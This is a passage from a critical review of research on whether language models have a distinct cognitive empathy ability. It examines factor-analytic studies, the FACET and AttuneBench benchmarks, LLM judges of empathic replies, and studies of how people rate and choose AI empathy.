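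A large general dimension doesn't rule out a separate cognitive empathy ability. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variance. This total, called the first component, explains 70% of the variance in the table above. It would also explain 70% if all six correlations were .60, in which case nothing would set the emotion tests apart.

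A few dozen models are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of .80 from one of .50. With 29 models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about .61 to .90 for the first and from about .16 to .73 for the second. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an earlier factor analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues. The fit of that analysis was well below the usual standard.

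Adding models helps only if they aren't near-copies of one another. Kearns describes another study, in which Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Companies may also release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the available models change quickly. A factor found in one year's models may therefore be missing from the next year's.

An alternative is to simulate many respondents with one model. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Its 13 survey items measure how useful and easy to use respondents find Amazon's product recommendations and whether they intend to buy again, although the paper describes the study as a test of "psychological reasoning". To get varied answers, the researchers picked a random answer to the first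 question, then had the model answer the rest one by one while it could see its earlier answers.

Li and colleagues report that the answers generally met the criteria for validity, including convergent and discriminant validity, although Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity. This was an early attempt to apply a full set of validity checks to language models, but it provides little evidence about emotion. If a model has rated the recommendations as easy to understand and still has that answer in context, it only has to recognise a similar statement to give a similar rating. Discriminant validity here shows that the model distinguished usefulness from ease of use while playing a shopper, not that it had two separate abilities.

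### Separating capability from size

Kearns used a much larger sample of 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, with their scores on 19 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. None of the problems was about emotion, and the closest kind was detecting sarcasm.

The average correlation between tasks was .64. Kearns then used each model's number of parameters to predict its scores and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to .48, so size explains some, but far from all, of why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. The number of parameters is also only a rough measure of how capable a model should be. It explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task, and two models of the same size can have very different training data.

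An ordinary factor analysis of the scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared and was related to size. Kearns argues that this factor mostly stands in for size. In Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", size influences several capabilities, and these influence the scores:

$$\text{capability} = w \times \log(\text{parameters}) + \text{remainder}$$

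$$\text{transformed score} = \text{loadings} \times \text{capabilities} + \text{error}$$

The transformation accounts for scores leveling off near the guessing rate for weak models and near 100% for strong ones. The weight *w* measures how strongly a capability depends on size, and the remainder represents differences between models of the same size.

With this model, three main factors replaced the single dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and reading off information, the second with common-sense judgement and the third with keeping track of several steps. Sarcasm belonged to the second factor, along with judgements about what caused an event.

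Kearns's transformation of the scores seems to have split the dominant factor. When Kearns transformed the scores in the same way but left size out, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size changed almost nothing. Kearns concludes instead that including size showed the general factor to be an illusion.

The structured model was also meant to predict scores on unseen tasks. Its average error was 22% lower than a principal-components method's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of the difference came from a single task. The structured approach is still a useful template for emotion research. Researchers could add several emotion tests to the 19 tasks and check whether those tests form their own factor or merge with the one that includes sarcasm.

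### Do tasks group together as they do in people?

Psychologists group tasks by the ability they are supposed to measure. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these groups hold for language models. They gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. None of the tasks included questions about emotions. The social reasoning group contained false-belief stories and questions about what one character thinks another thinks (recursive mindreading).

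The first component explained 39% of the variance in scores and correlated .80 with the logarithm of model size. When the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the first component's share fell to 27%. A second, weaker dimension remained, but it changed considerably with different model families in the sample.

Hou and colleagues tested the groups by predicting each task score from the model's general performance on the other tasks, then adding its results on tasks from the same group. If social reasoning is a separate ability in models, knowing how a model does on false-belief stories should improve the prediction for recursive mindreading. Across all 13 tasks, adding the same-group results reduced the error by 3%, with a confidence interval from −6% to 6%. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as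 well as the psychologists' groups.

The researchers ran simulations to see whether this test could have found real groups. When the simulated groups were about as distinct as in one sample of 345 people, the psychologists' division nearly always ranked among the best 5%. The weak result is therefore some evidence that these tasks group less strongly in models than in people. The direct comparison was less clear, because the difference between people and models could have been due to chance, even though tasks from the same group correlated more strongly than tasks from different groups in that human sample and not in the models. In a second sample, of 409 people, the answer depended on how the researchers scored one of the memory tests.

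No comparison was possible for social reasoning because none of the human samples had taken both social tasks. Some of the other tasks may not measure the same thing in models as they do in people. The word-list task isn't a good test of whether models have a separate memory ability, because the words stayed in the conversation and the models could reread them. The models recalled 13.5 of the 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people.

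### Is "awareness" distinct from reasoning?

The conclusion of Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *AwarenessBench* seems more favourable to separate abilities. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They conclude that awareness is "a distinct capability", because models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings or similar scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, can differ widely in awareness.

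That conclusion is about the average of all four parts, not social awareness. In the main example, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had almost the same Arena rating but awareness scores 24 points apart. The separate scores in Li and colleagues' appendix give an overall gap of 17 points, only 3 of which come from the social part. Most of the gap comes from self-awareness and situational awareness. The researchers also chose this pair because it had the largest difference, and among 18 models the largest difference can be large even when the two measures are closely related.

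An average score can also correlate weakly with other benchmarks because its parts are largely unrelated to one another. One part of the awareness score measures whether a model states the same preferences, such as its favourite ice cream flavour, when asked ten times. Correlations between the benchmark's 15 skills ranged from −.70 to .91. An average of such different parts may correlate weakly with GPQA without measuring any single distinct ability.

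The social part covers theory of mind, implied meaning, cultural norms and social cues. Emotion comes up mainly under social cues, where some of the 127 questions ask how a person would react or feel. The published example describes Kendall, who had a shirt torn off while crowd surfing at a concert. The options are that Kendall likes to party, is embarrassed or regrets losing the shirt, and a careful reader could defend any of them.

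The researchers removed every social question that three baseline models had all answered correctly. This made the test harder, but it may also have left a larger share of questions with doubtful answer keys, since capable models will often miss those. If such questions make up much of what remains, social scores will correlate less with general ability simply because they are noisier.

The appendix allows a more direct comparison. Across the 18 models, social awareness correlates .61 with situational awareness, which includes causal reasoning and planning how to stack blocks. That is much lower than EQ-Bench's .97, but with so few models the 95% interval is about .20 to .84. Noise in either score would also lower the correlation.

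### Do the three studies conflict?

| Study | Models | Closest material to emotion | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 open models | Detecting sarcasm | Tasks still correlate .48 after allowing for size |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 open models | False beliefs and recursive mindreading | Psychologists' task groups predict scores no better than many random groups |
| Li and colleagues (*AwarenessBench*) | 18 mostly large models | Some questions about people's reactions | Models with similar general scores can differ in overall awareness |

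Their conclusions conflict less than their wording suggests. A strong general dimension can exist alongside large differences between individual models, especially when all the models are fairly capable, as in *AwarenessBench*. EQ-Bench scores also correlated less with MMLU scores when the weaker models were excluded.

The other two studies are harder to reconcile. Kearns finds clusters of tasks with recognisable themes, while Hou and colleagues find that grouping tasks doesn't reliably improve predictions. But Kearns derived the clusters from the data and named them afterwards, and people can usually find a theme for a handful of tasks. Hou and colleagues ran a stricter test by choosing their groups in advance and testing them on new model families. Predictions still didn't reliably improve when they derived the groups from the data.

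All three studies provide only indirect evidence about cognitive empathy. None gave the models several emotion tests, so none could have found a separate emotion factor.

### What would show a separate ability?

The most direct evidence would be two emotion tests that agree with each other more than general ability can explain. Researchers can measure this with a partial correlation, which removes the part that both tests share with a general benchmark:

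$$r_{AB \cdot G} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AG}\,r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AG}^2)(1-r_{BG}^2)}}$$

If two emotion tests each correlate .90 with a general benchmark and .81 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for the benchmark is zero, and general ability explains all of their agreement. If they instead correlate .95 with each other, the partial correlation is .74, and they share something the benchmark doesn't measure. The benchmark is noisy too, so a small partial correlation would not be convincing evidence of a separate ability.

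The two tests should have different formats and different kinds of answer key. Otherwise their scores might correlate because some models are good at dividing points among four options, or because both keys contain the same stereotypes. A suitable pair would be a multiple-choice test based on appraisal theory and a test that uses real stories and scores answers against the writers' own reports.

A matched control test would show whether a model misses emotion questions because it can't follow the story. For each emotion question, researchers could write another about the same story that requires equally careful reading but no judgement about feelings. In the story about Susan, the control could ask whether her mother knows about the job offer. If a model answers the control questions correctly but misses the emotion questions, it can follow the story and lacks some other ability that the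 emotion questions require.

Total scores may also hide differences in how models fail, so SECEU's comparison of response patterns across scenarios was sensible, even though the test has few questions. "Emotion" may be more than one ability in models, since FACET finds a gap between recognising emotions and using that understanding in conversation.

Training experiments could provide better evidence than correlations. If training on emotional stories raised a model's scores on several unfamiliar emotion tests but left its scores on the control questions and MMLU unchanged, cognitive empathy would be at least partly separable from general capability. The case would be much stronger if a different kind of training raised the control and MMLU scores but not the emotion scores, because that would show that emotion tests aren't just easier to improve.

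An emotion score would also be more useful if it predicted something that general benchmarks don't. Researchers could take models with similar MMLU scores and check whether the ones that do better on the STEU are also better at working out what real people felt. If they aren't, MMLU would be just as good a guide to a model's cognitive empathy as the STEU.

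## Do models that answer emotion questions well also reply with empathy?

A model that correctly answers that Alfonso feels relief when his supervisor leaves may still write a clumsy reply to a user in the same situation. Whether scores on emotion questions predict how well a model replies is a question of criterion validity. Two benchmarks from May 2026, FACET and AttuneBench, measure both in the same models. Neither establishes whether the models best at recognising emotions are also best in conversation, because each covers only about ten models and the results depend heavily on the scoring.

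### FACET's questions

The Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET) has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Nine models took it, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Seven experts oversaw the items: two senior psychologists, three other psychologists and two licensed psychotherapists. OpenAI's o3 wrote a pilot set, which the experts rewrote into 228 sample items. Claude Sonnet 4, which later took the test itself, used these samples to write more than 800 candidates, and the experts filtered and revised them over several rounds.

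| Dimension | What the model does | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotions | Names the emotion in an openly emotional story | 60 |
| Hidden emotions | Names the emotion behind a sarcastic or polite remark | 60 |
| Emotion prediction | Works out what someone will feel from the situation | 60 |
| Social adequacy | Chooses the best response to a social dilemma | 60 |
| Crisis recognition | Rates a person's suicide risk on five levels | 60 |
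| Emotion matching, empathetic understanding, emotion deepening, emotion regulation, naturalness | Replies to a message from someone in difficulty | 180 in total |

The figure of 180 comes from subtracting the 300 questions from the total of 480. But FACET's description gives each dimension 60 items, which would make 600. The two totals are consistent if the five reply dimensions share some messages. The scoring instructions do use one message, about a boyfriend who worried about a female classmate on the user's birthday, to illustrate three of the five.

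In the three tasks about naming emotions, models choose from 62 labels (33 negative, 15 positive and 14 neutral or complex). The best score on hidden emotions in English was 38.33%, or 23 out of 60. Random guessing would score under 2%, so the models were clearly not just guessing, but the researchers call hidden emotions a bottleneck for every model they tested.

Strict scoring probably accounts for part of the low result. Twenty of the 60 hidden-emotion items have more than one correct label, and the model's answer has to match the experts' exactly. A model that got 23 items right but missed all 20 of these would have scored 58% on the other 40. With only 60 items, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

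One of the hidden-emotion items is about Mary, who discovers that her husband secretly deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When she confronts him, he says they were only chatting and he was clearing his phone's memory. Mary answers, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" Her words literally offer to get out of their way, so a reader has to notice the sarcasm and work out what she feels. The correct answer is "dissatisfaction / anger".

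A model could understand Mary and still get no credit, because the labels include jealousy, resentment, disappointment, humiliation and contempt, and a careful reader could defend any of them. Her last words are also odd in English. They probably translate a Chinese phrase meaning something like "Shall I leave you two alone?", in which the sarcasm would be much easier to hear. The researchers checked the two versions by translating items back into the original language, but that method can miss a sentence that is accurate though unidiomatic.

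An item from the social adequacy set has a more disputable answer. You are the best man at a friend's wedding, and you see the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party. You don't know what he and the bride have agreed about such behavior. The day before the ceremony, the bride, also a close friend, asks you privately whether you noticed anything unusual. The six options include telling her what you saw, saying you noticed nothing, suggesting that she talk to the groom, and advising her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts.

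The keyed answer is to advise the bride to postpone, because this protects her without accusing the groom. Many people would think that a close friend who asks a direct question deserves an honest answer. Others would tell her to ask the groom, since only the couple know their own rules. Advising her to postpone also hints that something happened without telling her what. The item tests whether a model agrees with the experts about honesty and loyalty. A model can predict exactly how the bride will feel under each option and still choose a different one from the experts.

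### FACET's conversations

The conversational part of FACET consists mostly of single replies to single messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares two models' replies on each of the five reply dimensions without seeing the models' names, picks a winner and gives the margin as one to five plus signs. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because LLM judges often favour the reply in a particular position. The scoring also penalises long replies. In English, a winning reply of 300 to 480 words has its margin reduced by one step, and a longer one has to be much better to win.

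The researchers turn the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. In the standard version, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. (FACET's appendix describes TrueSkill, a related system that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating.) These ratings are relative, so one of the nine models would come last even if all of them wrote excellent replies.

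In Chinese, GPT-5 ranked near the top on the questions but last on replies, a gap of 3.11 standard deviations between its two standings. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had a higher standing on replies than on questions, by 2.00 standard deviations in Chinese and 2.04 in English. The researchers sort the models into three profiles: better at questions, better at replies, or better at one or the other depending on the language. Doubao Seed 1.6 fits the third profile because it was much better at replies than at questions in Chinese but slightly worse in English.

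A large gap alone is not surprising, because if two sets of standardised scores are unrelated, a model's two scores typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations, and the model at the top of one list will usually be lower on the other. Some of the profiles may therefore come from noise and change if the researchers repeated the test with new items.

The ranking also depends on the judge's instructions, which describe a particular counselling style, with open questions, few suggestions and no stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel". One sample reply, to a user exhausted by work, begins, "Oh my, that sounds exhausting! Why not take some time off to relax?" A user who can't take time off might find this glib. It is rated above a formal reply with nearly the same advice, so a casual tone raises a model's score on this dimension.

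Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the replies and was instructed to penalise certain stock phrases. The researchers report that models that used many of these phrases got lower ratings, but this is partly a result of the instructions. They also infer that users find the phrases inauthentic, though no users rated the replies.

### What can nine models show?

A simple way to check whether good answers go with good replies is to rank the models on both and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

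$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. In FACET's published table, the rank correlation between average question score and average reply rating is about −.30 in Chinese and −.32 in English. Models that did better on the questions tended to do slightly worse in conversation.

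With nine models, the 95% confidence interval around either figure runs from roughly −.8 to .5, so the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive. A correlation as high as the .97 that Paech found between EQ-Bench and MMLU is unlikely. A developer who wants the best of these nine models for emotional conversation therefore shouldn't choose by question score.

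All nine models are large and capable. A wider range of models would probably raise the correlation, as with EQ-Bench and MMLU. TinyLlama, for example, would almost certainly have come last on both lists. FACET can therefore show that question scores are a poor way to choose between leading models, but it can't show that understanding emotions is irrelevant to replying well.

### Is FACET a validated test?

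The FACET paper states that the test is based on "rigorous psychometric validation". It claims high content validity because the items follow established theories and emotion categories, and high construct validity because the test separates models into distinct profiles.

The claim about content is reasonable, since psychologists designed the templates and checked the items, and the topics range from school and family to illness and social media. The claim about construct validity is much weaker, because almost any collection of noisy scores will give models different profiles. It would need evidence that a model keeps its profile on new items, or that FACET's recognition scores agree more with other emotion tests than with tests of general knowledge.

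Neither the article nor its appendices give Cronbach's alpha, a factor analysis or human scores. The missing human scores matter most for hidden emotions, where the models' top score was 38%. That score is a serious weakness if ordinary adults get 80% of those items right, but if adults get 40%, the models are about as good as people, and the items or their labels are too ambiguous.

The researchers checked the judge by having three psychological experts label replies to 75 questions, then measuring how well seven candidate judges agreed with them. They used kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 had the highest overall agreement, .67, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at .64. The researchers chose Gemini because its agreement was the most even across the five dimensions. Its kappa for naturalness was .57, compared with .43 for GPT-5 and .33 to .41 for the others.

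That is a defensible choice, but it meant that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a contest in which it also competed. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because a model may prefer replies written in its own style. There is no obvious sign that Gemini favoured itself, since in English its standing for replies was 2.05 standard deviations below its standing for questions. Still, GPT-5's last place rests on the judgments of one competing model. Repeating the comparisons with GPT-5 as the judge would show how far the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

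### When can a model judge empathy?

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested LLM judges much more thoroughly. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, 200 in total, in which one speaker describes a personal problem and the other offers support. Each dataset has its own framework (a set of rating questions), and the four frameworks have 21 questions in total. Three communication experts, three language models and a varying number of crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) rated the conversations.

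The researchers didn't treat anyone's rating as the right answer. They measured how well the experts agreed with one another and used this as the standard for everyone else. Their measure was weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O*ᵢⱼ is how often one rater gives a score of *i* and the other gives *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between the scores, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

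Across the 21 questions, median agreement was .58 between experts and .60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of .67). This tendency was much weaker among crowdworkers (.17). Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are nearly as reliable as experts and more reliable than crowdworkers.

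The comparison with experts slightly favors Gemini. The researchers compared individual experts with each other but compared Gemini with the median of all three. A median is less noisy than a single person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. An expert compared with the median of several colleagues would probably also have scored above .58.

Agreement depended heavily on the question:

| What the raters judged | Framework | Median agreement between experts |
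|---|---|---|
| How much practical advice the reply gives | Perceived Empathy | .77 |
| Whether it explores the person's experiences and feelings | EPITOME | .76 |
| Whether it encourages the person to say more | Lend an Ear | .69 |
| Whether it gives unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | .69 |
| Whether it shows understanding by paraphrasing | Lend an Ear | .43 |
| Whether it communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | EPITOME | .29 |

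Raters can agree on whether a reply gives advice or asks questions, because both are visible in the text. Even experts often disagreed on the last two rows, which are the closest to cognitive empathy. A judge that reliably detects questions can therefore still be unreliable at judging whether the writer understood the person.

The wording of a question may help experts agree. They agreed fairly well when asked, under the Perceived Empathy framework, whether a reply would make the person feel understood. But for eight of the framework's nine ratings, more than 90% of the variation in each could be predicted from the other ratings. The experts may have based nearly all their ratings on one overall impression.

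These results give some support to FACET's choice of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people wrote the supportive replies in all four datasets, so the study doesn't show that Gemini is equally reliable when it compares polished replies from language models, or that it is fair when one of those replies is its own.

### Asking the person in the conversation

An outside judge, human or machine, can only guess how a reply feels to the person who receives it. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked the recipients themselves. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with language models on topics such as debt, parents and breakups. *Introducing AttuneBench*, a summary by Pareto, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, reports a total of over 50,000 annotations.

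Each participant talked to one of eight older models without knowing which, for at least five exchanges. For each exchange, the participant then did the following:

- They checked the tags they had added during the conversation, which recorded changes in mood and their strength.
- They answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it gave advice before asking anything, and said for each whether they had wanted that.
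- They compared three versions of the reply: the original, a second attempt by the model after it had seen these preferences, and a version they had written themselves.

Eleven newer models then read the conversations one exchange at a time and predicted the participants' answers. The table shows how well each model predicted participants' emotions and their preferences between two replies. A perfect emotion score is 1, and guessing would score .50 on preferences.

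| Model | Emotions, exact labels | Emotions, partial credit | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .140 | .255 | .646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .138 | .250 | .637 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | .138 | .263 | .598 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .136 | .276 | .560 |
| GPT-5.5 | .141 | .261 | .538 |
| Mistral Large | .137 | .227 | .517 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .138 | .251 | .512 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .133 | .278 | .503 |
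| GPT-5.4 | .138 | .265 | .470 |
| Grok 4 | .135 | .269 | .461 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .106 | .257 | .450 |

Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotion recognition, preference prediction and reply quality are largely independent. The rank correlation between the emotion and preference scores is −.32 with partial credit for similar emotions, almost the same as in FACET, but .66 with exact labels. The models, conversations and preferences are the same in both cases, so the change in sign comes from how the emotions are scored.

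The positive figure is fragile because ten of the eleven models are within .008 of one another on exact labels. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no reliable differences between models on this measure (p = .099). The negative figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −.77 to .35. AttuneBench therefore leaves open whether models that recognize emotions better also know better what people want to hear.

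All the emotion scores are low, partly because the labels come from a 20-word mood questionnaire that includes "jittery", "alert" and "strong" but not "sad", "lonely" or "relieved". Someone grieving over a breakup would have to choose "upset" or "distressed", so a model could identify the grief correctly and still pick the wrong word.

The preference scores have a different problem. One of the three replies was the participant's own, and participants may have preferred it because they wrote it. A model could then score well by spotting which reply a human had written. Claude Opus 4.6, which came second at predicting preferences, was the only model that slightly favoured the human-edited replies over its own drafts. This fits that explanation, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came first, favoured its own drafts.

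Every model was 3 to 8 percentage points better at identifying what a reply had done than what the participant had wanted. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at picking the preferred reply but the worst at predicting which features participants had said they wanted. This may be because people don't choose according to their stated wishes, or because a model can pick the better reply without being able to identify why it is better.

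People also found the task hard. In a pilot study, three outsiders read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' preferences. Their accuracy ranged from .50, which is no better than guessing, to .72. The transcript may often not show what a person wants from a reply.

The models also wrote their own replies, but the participants never saw them. Mistral Large, another judge that was also one of the models tested, rated the replies, and its ratings correlated at most .25 with any other measure. AttuneBench therefore includes participants' reports of what they felt and wanted, but not their opinions of the newer models' replies.

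Findings about groups of people are especially uncertain because there were only eleven participants. Emotion scores were 35% lower for participants with a mental health diagnosis, which Pareto calls worrying, and all eleven models showed the drop. But the comparison is between five people and six, and one participant supplied 50 of the conversations while another supplied two. A few people's habits in tagging their moods could therefore produce much of the difference.

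### From the user's emotion to the model's reply

A model could register a user's emotion but fail to use it in its reply. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) looked for this gap in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They call registering the emotion cognitive empathy and producing a suitable reply affective empathy, although affective empathy normally means sharing a feeling.

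A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave Llama 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the emotion from a layer's numbers. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the emotion.

The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, was right 64% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words in the description, without the model, reached 55%. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from words that reveal the emotion, such as "scared" in a description labelled "afraid". The probe's nine-point lead over this classifier suggests that the model also represents something beyond individual words.

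While writing a reply, Llama gave emotion-related words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as the other words. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier text when it produces the next word. The researchers chose the emotion-related words by how closely the model's numerical representation of each word matched the emotion. They note that attention to a word doesn't prove that it influenced the reply.

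To compare the message with the reply, they defined a direction for each emotion, the average of its 400 descriptions minus the average of all 4,000. They then measured how closely each text matched that direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The difference is what they call drift:

$$\text{drift} = \cos(\text{message}, \text{emotion}) - \cos(\text{reply}, \text{emotion})$$

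Across 200 messages, the average similarity fell from .239 in the messages to .125 in the replies. The drop was largest for "furious" (.27) and "angry" (.23), and close to zero for "hopeful" (.02). For "grateful" it was negative (−.07), so the replies expressed gratitude more strongly than the messages did.

This pattern doesn't show that the replies lacked empathy, because a user who is furious about a dented car door rarely needs the model to sound angry too. FACET's judge instructions, for example, recommend an understanding but calm tone towards an angry person. Low similarity could mean that the model ignored the anger or responded to it well, and nobody rated the replies to find out which.

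The researchers also told Llama to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences, which encouraged a calm tone. In a stronger experiment, researchers would weaken the model's representation of the user's anger and have people rate the replies before and after. If the replies got worse, that would mean recognizing the anger contributes to them.

### Higher ratings, different choices

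Most studies of empathic replies judge them by people's ratings, and people often rate models very highly. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports one such result. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) used four studies to examine both how people rate empathic replies from humans and AI and which source they choose to receive empathy from.

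Participants rated the AI's replies as better and more empathic than people's, and said they felt more heard and cared for. Even trained crisis responders' replies mostly got lower ratings than the AI's. Participants still preferred to receive empathy from a person, a mismatch that Wenger and Cameron call the "AI empathy choice paradox" in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026). Frequent users of AI were no more willing than others to choose its empathy.

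Perceived effort may explain part of the ratings. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, and they generally found replies that seemed effortful more empathic. A model can produce a long, attentive message with little effort, so signs of effort are much less informative in a chatbot's reply than in a letter from a friend. Wenger adds that it is unclear whether participants perceived effort in the AI or answered as if it were human.

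A benchmark based on ratings and one based on choices could therefore rank the same replies in opposite orders. Choices also reflect who the reply comes from, so they aren't simply the better measure. Someone may prefer a friend's awkward message to a chatbot's eloquent one because the friend knows them and took the trouble to write. That preference is weak evidence of which one understood the problem better.

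Neither measure tests cognitive empathy directly. A warm reply can get a high rating even if it misreads the person, and an accurate reply can sound cold. One of AttuneBench's yes-or-no questions comes closer, because it asks whether the reply's claims about the participant's emotions match what the participant expressed. Researchers could have people talk to several dozen models without knowing which is which and answer that question after every reply. Correlating those answers with the models' scores on the STEU or EmoBench would directly test whether the scores predict understanding in conversation.
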